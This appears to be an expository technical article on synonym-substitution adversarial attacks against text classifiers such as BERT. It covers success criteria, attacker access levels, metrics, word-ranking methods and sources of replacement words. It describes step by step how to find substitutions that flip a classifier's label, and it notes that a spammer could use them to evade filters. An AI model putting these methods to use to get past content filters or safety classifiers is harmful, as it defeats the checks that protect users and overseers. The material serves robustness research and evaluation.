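# Synonym-substitution attacks on text classifiers: ranking words, replacing them and preserving meaning

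## What a synonym-substitution attack is and what counts as success

A synonym-substitution attack searches for word replacements that keep a text's meaning but change a language model's output. The usual target is a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. Researchers mostly run these attacks to find out how much a classifier's output depends on particular words, but a spammer could use the same search to get past a filter.

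*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from its attack, TextFooler. The attack started with one line of a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The target model (the model under test, here a small neural network that reads a text one word at a time) then changed its label from negative to positive.

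Most readers would take both versions as a complaint about the film. "Engineered" is arguably slightly kinder than "contrived", which is nearly always an insult in film criticism, and such small shifts in meaning matter a good deal when measuring how often attacks succeed. Replacing a single word is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, that gave "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the same classifier was almost certain the line was negative.

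### The formal definition

Write F for the target model, X for the original text and X_adv for the altered one. Jin and colleagues count the altered text as valid if

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X)  and  Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε.

Sim is a function that gives any pair of texts a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the tester will accept. It is easy to check whether the label changed. Arguments about published attacks are mostly about what Sim measures and how low the tester set ε. Some papers limit the distance between the two texts instead of requiring a minimum similarity. *SEP-Attack* (2026) requires this distance to be at most ε, so a larger ε makes its test looser.

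Attackers start only from texts that the target model labels correctly, since a text it already gets wrong needs no attack. A fall in confidence (the probability that the model gives to the correct label) doesn't count as success by itself. If the probability of "negative" drops from 99% to 51%, the model still labels the text negative, so the attack has failed. A tester may well want to know about the drop, though, and attacks use such drops to work towards a change of label.

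Work on certified robustness starts from the same idea but tries to prove that no substitution can change a label. *S-GBT* (2026) gives every word a set of synonyms and considers every text in which each word is either the original or one of its synonyms. A robust classifier must give all of these texts the same label, so an attack succeeds if it finds one that gets a different label. This version has no separate Sim and relies on the synonym sets to preserve meaning, so one bad synonym in a set makes texts with a different meaning count as valid.

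The space is large even for a short text. The line about the characters has eight content words, and if each had ten synonyms, there would be 11⁸ versions of the line, about 214 million. That is too many to submit to a classifier in practice, so an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. If it finds no successful substitution, that is some evidence that the classifier is robust, but not proof.

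### Why text needs explicit constraints

Adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, first became well known in image recognition. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, recall the standard case, in which a little noise, invisible to a person, makes a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. For images, limiting how much the pixels may change is nearly enough to keep the correct label the same, because a picture that looks unchanged still shows a panda.

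Text offers no such limit. As TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out (NLP is natural language processing, and TextAttack is an open-source library for running these attacks), two different texts can always be told apart. Small edits can also have large effects. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. An attack that could swap "amazing" for "awful" would change any decent sentiment classifier's answer, but the new answer would be correct. Changing one word can also make a sentence nonsensical. Xu and colleagues therefore ask that the altered text be fluent and keep the same correct label, as well as being similar to the original. Image researchers can usually take fluency and an unchanged label for granted.

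Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the possible requirements into four constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts. They illustrated the constraints with a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | Altered line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The two texts mean the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
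| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Which of these constraints matter depends on the attacker and the target. In the cases that Morris and colleagues describe, a plagiarised paper meant to pass a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has tampered with it and don't mind, as long as it still says the same thing. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, because a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Synonym-substitution attacks aim to meet all four constraints, and some enforce the overlap constraint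 by capping the number of changed words. Human judges are needed to assess how often the attacks meet them.

A substitution that preserves a text's meaning normally preserves its correct label too, so attacks reuse the original label instead of having someone relabel the altered text. But if the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning and still change the correct label, as Morris and colleagues note. A model that then switches its answer has made no mistake. The same problem should arise wherever the label depends on wording rather than content, as in guessing who wrote a text.

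A slight loss of meaning can also be harmless in one task but change the correct answer in another. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would hardly affect the review's verdict.

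### Vectors, tags and word forms

An attack may try hundreds of altered texts for each original, so it needs automatic stand-ins for these judgements.

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

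The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Words with close vectors aren't always synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of "fast" and "slow", which have close vectors because they appear in the same contexts. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which are ordinary word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Methods for attacking images don't carry over directly to text, partly because a slightly altered word vector may not correspond to any word, whereas a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel.

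A part-of-speech tag marks a word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Attacks compare tags to reject replacements that can't fill the same slot in the sentence, but this filter misses some errors. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", an error they link to "biking" being usable as a noun as well as a verb.

Inflection is the grammatical form of a word, such as its tense, number or person. "Waste", "wastes" and "wasted" are inflections of one word, whose dictionary form, or lemma, is "waste". Derivation forms a new word from an existing one, such as "wasteful" from "waste", and the new word is often a different part of speech. A replacement needs the same inflection as the word it replaces. A mismatch reads badly, and a classifier may also react to the inflection alone. Morris and colleagues give the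 example of a review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Replacing "film" with "films" changed a BERT classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

The substitute must also be a matched-sense synonym, meaning a synonym for the sense the word has in that sentence. TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other." "Show" can mean "testify to" in other sentences, but not in this one, and the inflection is also wrong.

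A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a single vector, much as a word vector represents a single word. The cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts can serve as Sim. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), which models an adversary who rewords emails to pass a spam filter, suggests 0.9 as a possible minimum similarity. Such a threshold means little until someone has compared it with human judgements for the encoder being used.

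### What the attacker can see

An attack's options depend heavily on what the target model returns. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model itself and so can compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as each number in the input changes. One backward pass through the network is enough to estimate every word's influence.

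In the soft-label setting, the attacker submits texts and receives only the model's confidence in each label, expressed as a probability. TextFooler, which works in this setting, removes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls. This takes one query (one call to the target model) per word before the attack replaces anything.

In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label, such as "positive" or "negative". Removing one word usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker gets no graded signal and has to learn from the occasional change. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that this is the realistic case, since most commercial interfaces don't return confidence scores. They add that queries cost money and that sending many near-identical texts may expose the attacker. Recent hard-label papers therefore include a query budget in the problem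 definition, so the attacker must find an altered text that changes the label and keeps the meaning within a fixed number of queries. *SEP-Attack* instead searches on a group of substitute models, then tries a selection of the resulting texts on the real target.

Somebody testing their own model has no reason to limit the attack, and can use the model's probabilities or gradients. But if outsiders see only the labels a deployed system returns, a success rate from an attack that used probabilities doesn't support a claim about what they could do to that system.

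### How to measure success

Papers commonly report four quantities, including the attack success rate and after-attack accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an altered version that changes the predicted label and meets the constraints. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy after every successful alteration is applied.

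These two measures are not complements, though people often treat them as if they were. TextAttack's documentation has a worked example with 200 film reviews. The attack in it misspells words, but the arithmetic is the same for synonyms. The model got 43 reviews wrong before the attack, which left 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128 and failed on 29.

- Attack success rate: 128 / 157 = 81.5%
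- After-attack accuracy: 29 / 200 = 14.5%

The two are linked by the accuracy before the attack, which was 157 / 200, or 78.5%:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A weaker model with an original accuracy of 60% and the same attack success rate would end up at about 11%. It would look more fragile, but only because it misclassified more of the original texts. Comparing two models by after-attack accuracy therefore also requires their original accuracies.

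Definitions also vary in wording. Jin and colleagues' numbers fit the usual definition of success rate, although they describe it as the number of wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which sounds like a different measure. On Yelp reviews, one model's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 2.1%, and 1 − 2.1/96.0 gives the 97.8% success rate they report.

The perturbed-word rate is the share of a text's words that the attack replaced. In the line about the characters, it is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The rate is coarse for short texts, where changing one word in a five-word line makes it 20%. For long texts, it can make an attack look less disruptive than it is. Changing ten words in a 215-word review gives a rate below 5%, but a reader may still find every change jarring.

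The last quantity is the number of queries. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's query count grows roughly in proportion to text length, at about two to eight queries per word. Liang and colleagues compare hard-label attacks under a cap of 100 queries per text, which TextFooler would often exceed on texts longer than a few sentences.

None of the four shows how strict the constraints were. A lower ε lets more altered texts through, which raises the attack success rate even if the search is no better. The developers of TextAttack therefore advise against comparing published attacks without first matching their constraints, since a higher success rate may only reflect looser constraints.

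### The procedure

Synonym substitution is one of several ways to alter a text. Misspelling attacks change characters inside words in the hope that readers will still understand them, but a spellchecker can undo much of the change. Insertion attacks add words, and related methods remove them. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, so they can't guarantee much overlap with the original. Morris and colleagues describe synonym substitution as an easier way to produce some of the paraphrases that a full rewriting system might.

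Roth and colleagues observe that many published attacks differ from one another in only one component. A typical attack that relies on probabilities has five steps, though the checks in the last step often run during the search, on each replacement.

1. Give each word an importance score: how much the target model's output changes when the attacker removes the word, masks it (puts a blank in its place) or replaces it.
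2. Gather a candidate set of possible replacements for each word, from a thesaurus, from nearby word vectors or from a language model's predictions for the gap.
3. Put each candidate into the same inflection as the original word, and discard those that are the wrong part of speech.
4. Replace words one at a time, usually in order of importance, until the label changes or the attacker runs out of words or queries.
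5. Check that the altered text passes the constraints, above all that it still means what the original meant.

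## Scoring words by their effect on the prediction

TextFooler begins by ranking words by their effect on the prediction, because replacing words at random would waste most of the changes on words that hardly affect it. Jin and colleagues observe that only some keywords strongly influence a model's prediction, and they link this to a finding by Niven and Kao (2019) that BERT attends to statistical cues in certain words.

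The weak version of the premise is that some words affect the prediction much more than others. If so, changing the highest-ranked words should alter far more labels than changing the same number of random words. An attack needs only this version. The strong version, which is needed to claim that a classifier "just looks for keywords", is that the prediction depends on keywords and very little on how the sentence combines them, so scrambling the sentence should not change it.

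### The deletion score

TextFooler scores a word by deleting it. Let P_Y(X) be the probability that the target model gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the label stays the same, the importance score is the drop in confidence:

I(w) = P_Y(X) − P_Y(X∖w)

If deleting the word changes the label to Z, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability:

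I(w) = [P_Y(X) − P_Y(X∖w)] + [P_Z(X∖w) − P_Z(X)]

In an invented example, the model assigns the negative film review "A dull script wastes two gifted actors" a probability of 0.94 for "negative" and 0.06 for "positive".

- Without "dull", the probability of "negative" falls to 0.71 and the label stands. The score is 0.94 − 0.71 = 0.23.
- Without "wastes", "negative" falls to 0.46 and "positive" rises to 0.54, so the label changes. The score is (0.94 − 0.46) + (0.54 − 0.06) = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

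"Wastes" therefore ranks above "dull". Its score is about four times as high, though deleting it reduced confidence only about twice as much. With only two labels, any confidence one loses goes to the other, so the extra term doubles the score of any word whose deletion changes the label. This doesn't change the order of the words.

With more than two labels, the extra term can change how the words rank. Suppose a news classifier gives "world" a probability of 0.60 and "sport" 0.10. Deleting one word lowers "world" to 0.35 but leaves it the most likely label, so that word scores 0.25. Deleting another word lowers "world" only to 0.40 but raises "sport" to 0.45. The second word scores 0.20 for the drop in "world" plus 0.35 for the rise in "sport". Its total of 0.55 ranks it above the first word, although deleting it lowers the probability of the correct label by less.

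A score can also be negative. Deleting "gifted", the only word of praise in the invented review, would probably make the model more certain that the review is negative, so TextFooler would rank the word low. *PromptRobust* (2023), which applies the deletion score to prompts for large language models, instead uses the absolute change in the model's loss, a measure of error that rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. A word whose removal helps the model can therefore rank as high as one whose removal hurts it. *PromptRobust* also rescales the scores so that the lowest in each prompt is 0 and the highest is 1. Even a prompt in which no word matters much then has a word with a score of 1, so comparing scores between prompts makes little sense.

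After ranking the words, Jin and colleagues use lists from the language-processing libraries NLTK and spaCy to remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "when" and "none". Replacing these words tends to make the text ungrammatical. Because TextFooler removes them after scoring, it uses a query to score the "A" in the invented review and then discards the result. Removing stop words first would give the same ranking with fewer queries.

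Removing stop words can also hide the model's dependence on some of them. "None" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a model may well rely on it, but the attack will never change it. A tester who wants to know what the model depends on should keep the stop words' scores, even if the attack doesn't replace those words.

### Other scores for the same job

Deleting a word moves every later word one place to the left. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps the later words in position. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines word saliency as the drop in the correct label's probability when an unknown word, one outside the model's vocabulary, replaces the original word. The unknown word's vector starts as all zeros. BERT-Attack uses a mask instead, according to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021). Like deletion, both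 methods need the model's probabilities and one query per word.

Scoring each word by deleting it gives nearly the same results as scoring it by substituting the unknown word. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several rankings while holding the permitted replacements and the constraints fixed. Its 15 comparisons covered two kinds of classifier, three datasets and three sources of replacement words. The success rates for deletion and the unknown word never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

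Neither score takes into account whether a word has a useful replacement. A review's label may depend heavily on "actors", but if no candidate for "actors" moves the model's confidence, there is little point in trying it first. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, present an attack called TAMPERS that scores a word by the largest drop that any of its candidates causes:

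S(w) = max over c in C(w) of [P_Y(X) − P_Y(X with c in place of w)]

C(w) is the candidate set for w. TAMPERS allows up to 50 candidates for each content word (roughly, any word that isn't a stop word), and each candidate requires a query. "Dull", "script", "wastes", "gifted" and "actors" alone could take 250 queries, whereas deletion needs seven for the whole review. Some of these queries are useful later, because TAMPERS goes on to use the best candidate it found for each word. Another attack, PWWS, multiplies word saliency by a similar measure of the gain from the best candidate.

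This kind of score depends on the quality of the candidate set. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, TAMPERS turned "A good film with a solid pedigree" into "A harmless film with a solid pedigree". "Harmless" is a poor synonym for "good" and much fainter praise. A candidate like that can give a word a high score only because it changes what the review says.

An attacker who has the model itself can avoid querying word by word. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use gradients in A2T, an attack they built to be cheap enough for producing training examples. Their score is

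I(w) = ‖∇ₑL‖₁

where L is the loss and e is the vector for w. The bars mean that the absolute values of the gradient's components are added up. Scoring a text takes one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass. Yoo and Qi tried this ranking in TextFooler on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, with a BERT classifier as the target. The running time fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

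BERT splits some words into pieces, and papers differ in how they combine the pieces' gradients. Yoo and Qi average them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which ranks words to detect texts that an attacker has altered, adds up their sizes. This should rank words with many pieces higher, and such words are often rare or technical.

A gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in a word's vector, but a synonym has a different vector. Roth and colleagues point out that using the gradient to approximate the effect of a substitution assumes that the loss is close to linear and that every other word stays fixed, and they doubt that either assumption usually holds. The size of the gradient also has no sign, so "gifted" could score as high as "dull".

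Yoo and Qi cite the earlier benchmark as evidence that gradient ranking is competitive with deletion. The benchmark supports this for the counter-fitted vectors they use as their source of replacements, but less so for HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. With HowNet replacements and a BERT classifier trained on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset, attacks succeeded on 68.4% of texts using gradient order, compared with 82.6% using random order and 84.8% using deletion.

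Some scores are based on many altered versions of the text. LIME, a general method for explaining predictions, masks random sets of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction. *LimeAttack* (2023) reports a test of LIME in place of deletion in an attack with access to the classifier's probabilities. Success rates on short film reviews were similar, but the attack changed fewer words with deletion.

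*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts from the deletion ranking, then fits a logistic regression to the results of earlier queries to estimate which words help an attack succeed. After this step, a word's rank no longer reflects how much it contributes to the original prediction.

### Ranking words when only labels are visible

If the target model returns only a label, nearly every word gets a deletion score of zero. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, avoids this problem by ranking whole sentences first.

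The attack submits each sentence to the model separately. It joins the sentences whose label differs from that of the full text, then adds the others to see how many it takes to restore the original label. Suppose a negative review reads "The costumes are lovely. The plot is a mess. The ending drags." The model labels the first sentence positive and the other two negative. If it labels the costume and plot sentences together as negative, the plot sentence has level 1 importance, the highest level. A sentence that can restore the label only together with one other added sentence has level 2, and so on.

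Within the sentences, TextDecepter orders the words by part of speech. For sentiment, it puts adjectives, verbs and adverbs before nouns, pronouns and prepositions, and adjectives before adverbs. Saxena reasons that in "The movie was very bad", "bad" sets the sentiment and "very" only strengthens it.

These rules come from the attacker's knowledge of English, not from the target model. They would rank "gifted" high in the invented review, although deleting it would probably make the model more certain. When a text has only one sentence, ranking sentences doesn't help, so the ranking of its words depends on these rules alone.

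Trying combinations of sentences can also require many queries. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each extra sentence, reaching about a million for 20 sentences, but the search usually stops much earlier. On IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, the complete attack took between 1,230 and 1,918 queries on average, depending on the target model and the part-of-speech filter. TextFooler took between 524 and 1,134 in Jin and colleagues' tests on the same datasets and types of classifier.

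| Score | Access needed | Cost of scoring a text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Probabilities | One query per word |
| Unknown word or mask | Probabilities | One query per word |
| Best candidate (TAMPERS) | Probabilities | Up to 50 queries per content word |
| Gradient (A2T) | The model itself | One forward and one backward pass |
| Sentences, then parts of speech (TextDecepter) | Labels only | At worst, doubles with each extra sentence |

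The first three also need one query for the original text.

### Ranked order against random order

Jin and colleagues tested the weak version of the premise by removing the ranking step from TextFooler. They picked the words to replace at random, but replaced the same share of words and chose the replacements in the same way. They attacked BERT on MR (single sentences from film reviews), AG's News (news stories sorted into four topics) and SNLI.

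| | MR | AG | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed-word rate | 16.7% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After-attack accuracy, ranked words | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| After-attack accuracy, random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

Attacks that ranked the words succeeded 87%, 87% and 96% of the time, while attacks that chose words at random succeeded 21%, 14% and 34% of the time. The AG result is the most striking. Those texts average 43 words, so changing 22% of them means nine or ten changes, and that many random changes usually didn't change the label. This is good evidence that a minority of words have most of the influence on the prediction.

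The size of the gap depends on the fixed perturbed-word rate, though. Yoo and colleagues also tested random order, but they let each attack continue until the label changed or it had tried every word. In nine of their 15 comparisons, the success rate for random order was within two percentage points of the rate for deletion order. With BERT on MR and replacements from counter-fitted vectors, random order did slightly better, at 17.6% against 17.0%. (These success rates are much lower than TextFooler's because Yoo and colleagues set stricter constraints.) The gap was widest with BERT on Yelp reviews and replacements from HowNet, where deletion order succeeded on 91.9% of texts and random order on 72.3%.

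Given enough changes, an attack that replaces words in random order reaches the influential ones, but it alters more of the text. Among the Yelp texts that every method in the HowNet comparison attacked successfully, random order changed 7.5% of the words and deletion order changed 5.1%. The main benefit of ranking is therefore fewer changes, which helps to preserve the meaning. Ranking takes more queries, however. In the MR case, deletion order took 29 queries per successful attack and random order took 12. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion and unknown-word rankings beat random order at all but the smallest query budgets.

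### Direct tests of keyword reliance

Neither experiment provides much evidence about the strong version of the premise, because both change words and leave the sentence structure alone. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) instead kept the words and shuffled their order. They tested classifiers built on BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

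For each classifier, they took equal numbers of correctly classified examples from each label and shuffled the words in one sentence of each example. A classifier that depended fully on word order should then do no better than chance, which was 50%.

| Task | Still correct after shuffling |
|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatically acceptable? | 50.7% |
| RTE: does one text entail the other? | 75.7% |
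| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% |
| SST-2: is a line from a film review positive? | 84.0% |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% |

The classifiers' confidence also stayed high; on SST-2, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.96. Swapping two nouns had even less effect on most tasks, although it often changed the meaning. One classifier gave the same answer when "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

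An unchanged sentiment label is not necessarily a fault, since the words alone may be enough to determine it. Most people would guess that "the film thrilling performances are 's" came from a positive review, and Pham and colleagues note that human readers can often cope with scrambled sentences. The Apollo question is a more serious case because the passage no longer answers it.

Pham and colleagues then asked whether one word could account for the sentiment results. They used LIME to find the most important word in each SST-2 line that a RoBERTa classifier got right under all five of their shuffles. These lines made up about 65% of the held-out development set. About 57% of the words they found appeared in a published list of positive and negative words. Among those, the correct label was positive for every positive word and negative for 94.4% of the negative words. They concluded that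 a single word can predict at least 60% of the labels.

That conclusion looks too strong. LIME picks the word that best supports the classifier's prediction, and every prediction here was correct, so the method itself produces some agreement between word and label. The words that appeared in the list also cover only about 37% of the development set (57% of 65%). The result does show that these classifiers' predictions usually agree with one strongly positive or negative word.

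For pairs of texts, Pham and colleagues have better evidence, because they intervened on the model itself. They found that 15 of the QNLI classifier's 144 attention heads, the components that link words in the input to one another, matched similar words in the question and the passage. Switching off those 15 cut accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads left it at 97.0%. The cue in this case was overlap between the two texts, not a few strong keywords. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) gives related examples, in which RoBERTa models that classify by filling a gap in a prompt wrongly answered "entailment" for some pairs of sentences that shared many words.

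Other results count against the strong version as a general claim about language models. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that even models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, and that a range of tasks outside GLUE require word order. Sensitivity to word order also varied by task in Pham and colleagues' tests, which scored it from 0, where shuffling has no effect, to 1, where accuracy falls to chance. The SST-2 classifiers scored 0.32, but RoBERTa classifiers scored 0.63 on ANLI, a harder entailment test.

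Training can also make a classifier more sensitive to word order. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, then trained it on SST-2 as usual. Its accuracy on shuffled lines fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, while its accuracy on normal lines hardly changed (from 94.5% to 94.2%). So the standard classifier didn't have to be insensitive to word order to perform well. All these experiments used models of BERT's generation, so the percentages may not apply to current large language models.

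### How to read a high score

Deleting a word often makes a text ungrammatical. Without "wastes", "A dull script wastes two gifted actors" has no verb, and the model may have seen few texts like that in training. Some of the drop in confidence could come from the broken grammar rather than the lost meaning of "wastes". Replacing the word with an unknown-word token or a mask keeps the position filled, but the result is also unnatural. If deletion and masking produce very different rankings, a tester should be wary of both.

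A word's score also depends on the other words in the text. Removing "wastes" from the invented review leaves some praise for the actors, so its score of 0.96 probably comes partly from the presence of "gifted" and might be lower in a review without that word. *PromptRobust* found an odd case of this in prompts, where adding the irrelevant phrase "and true is true" made the model focus more on the label "not_entailment".

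Deleting one word at a time can understate the importance of redundant keywords. Suppose a model gives the invented review "A dull, tedious, lifeless film" a 0.98 probability of being negative. Deleting any one of the adjectives leaves two others, so the probability may fall only to 0.97. Each adjective then scores 0.01, although deleting all three would remove almost all the evidence that the review is negative. Low scores for every word therefore don't show that the model isn't relying on keywords. LIME works better here because some of its masked texts will lack several of the adjectives at once.

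A high score shows that the model's output is sensitive to the word in this text, but the output may depend on other words too. If it depended on every word in a sentence, all of them would score high. Even a perfect classifier should change its prediction when "not" is deleted from "This is not a good film", so a large deletion score isn't evidence of a mistake. Replacing "wastes" with "squanders" is a fairer test because it preserves the review's meaning. To find out whether the model relies on the keyword alone, a tester can keep "wastes" and change the words around it. A model that labels "The film wastes no time" as negative is probably responding to "wastes" rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

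## Finding replacement words

After ranking the words of a text, an attack needs a set of candidate replacements for each word it may change. Suppose the first word to change is "recommend", in a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee (2022) use this sentence in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* to show that even a good thesaurus can supply the wrong word.

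### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet is a database of English that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In the review, "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". In "The travel agent recommends not to travel amid the pandemic", the word means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". Changing the review to "I highly commend it" keeps the reviewer's meaning but sounds a little stiff, while "I highly urge it" is very unnatural English.

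*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that pools the synonyms of every sense of a word and picks the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. If "urge" lowers it more than "commend" does, PWWS picks "urge", whichever sense the sentence uses. This rule does not guard against synonyms from the wrong sense, and may well favour them. A more careful attack would work out which sense the sentence uses and take candidates only from that sense.

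Some of the replacements are good. In Ren and colleagues' examples, replacing "hilarious" with "uproarious" was enough to change one classifier's label, and replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" was enough to change another's. Other replacements are synonyms for a different sense of the word than the one used in the text. PWWS turned a police chief into a "police headman" and, in a long text from Yahoo! Answers, "Car boot sale" into "Railroad rush sale". In a news story that Chiang and Lee reproduce, "blood" was replaced with "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood.

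### Names and numbers

Names rarely have synonyms, so PWWS handles them separately. For each named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, it adds another entity of the same type to the candidate set. It chooses the most frequent one that doesn't appear in texts with the correct label. PWWS treats numbers as entities too. In the published examples of negative film reviews, the replacement number was always 7, the most frequent number in the positive class's dictionary.

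Ren and colleagues' own examples suggest that the resulting change in meaning is not as slight as they think. In a negative review with the line "i gave this movie 1/10! cause that was the lowest", PWWS changed "1/10" to "7", and the classifier became 90% confident that the review was positive. A rating is about the most direct statement of opinion a review can contain. The altered review contradicts itself, and a classifier that gives some weight to the 7 isn't obviously making a mistake.

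Another reviewer complained of needing "three attempts to get through this movie". Changing "three" to "seven" alters the claim, but if anything makes it more negative. The classifier was therefore wrong to switch to positive, apparently because it had learned to associate the number 7 with praise. A tester may want to know about that mistake, but it isn't evidence about synonyms, because the swap changed a fact in the review.

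The rule for choosing entities makes the problem worse because it selects names associated with other labels. In a news classifier, replacing a company's name with one that never appears in business stories could make the new topic label partly correct. When using PWWS, it would be better to either turn these swaps off or report the attacks that succeed with them separately.

### Counter-fitted word vectors

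TextFooler takes its candidates from the words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to the original word's. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, which adjusts already trained vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues developed it for dialogue systems, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" would lead the system to suggest the wrong restaurant.

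The method measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then adds up three kinds of penalty:

- Each antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − d). The cost disappears once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
- Each synonym pair costs d, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way.
- Each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start costs max(0, d_new − d_old), so the method penalises old neighbours for drifting apart.

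Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have d = 0.3. The penalty is 0.7 if they are antonyms, which the method pushes apart, and 0.3 if they are synonyms, which it pulls together. The third penalty preserves most of what the original vectors captured about the rest of the vocabulary. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted all three penalties equally and moved the vectors step by step to reduce the total. They used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took under two minutes on a laptop.

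Their example lists of nearest neighbours show what changed:

| Word | Before counter-fitting | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The method removes "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the nearest neighbours of "expensive", as intended. But the neighbours include "afford", which isn't a synonym of "expensive", and those of "British" include "BBC", which can't replace it in most sentences. A nearest-neighbour search always returns as many words as the attacker asks for, even if the word has fewer synonyms.

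Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Counter-fitting raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for another set, Paragram-SL999. It failed to fix some false synonyms in Paragram-SL999, including "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast".

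Accounts differ on which word vectors TextFooler uses. Chiang and Lee call them counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but they are called counter-fitted Paragram-SL999 vectors in TextAttack's source code. The second looks right, because Jin and colleagues say they chose vectors with the best published results on SimLex-999.

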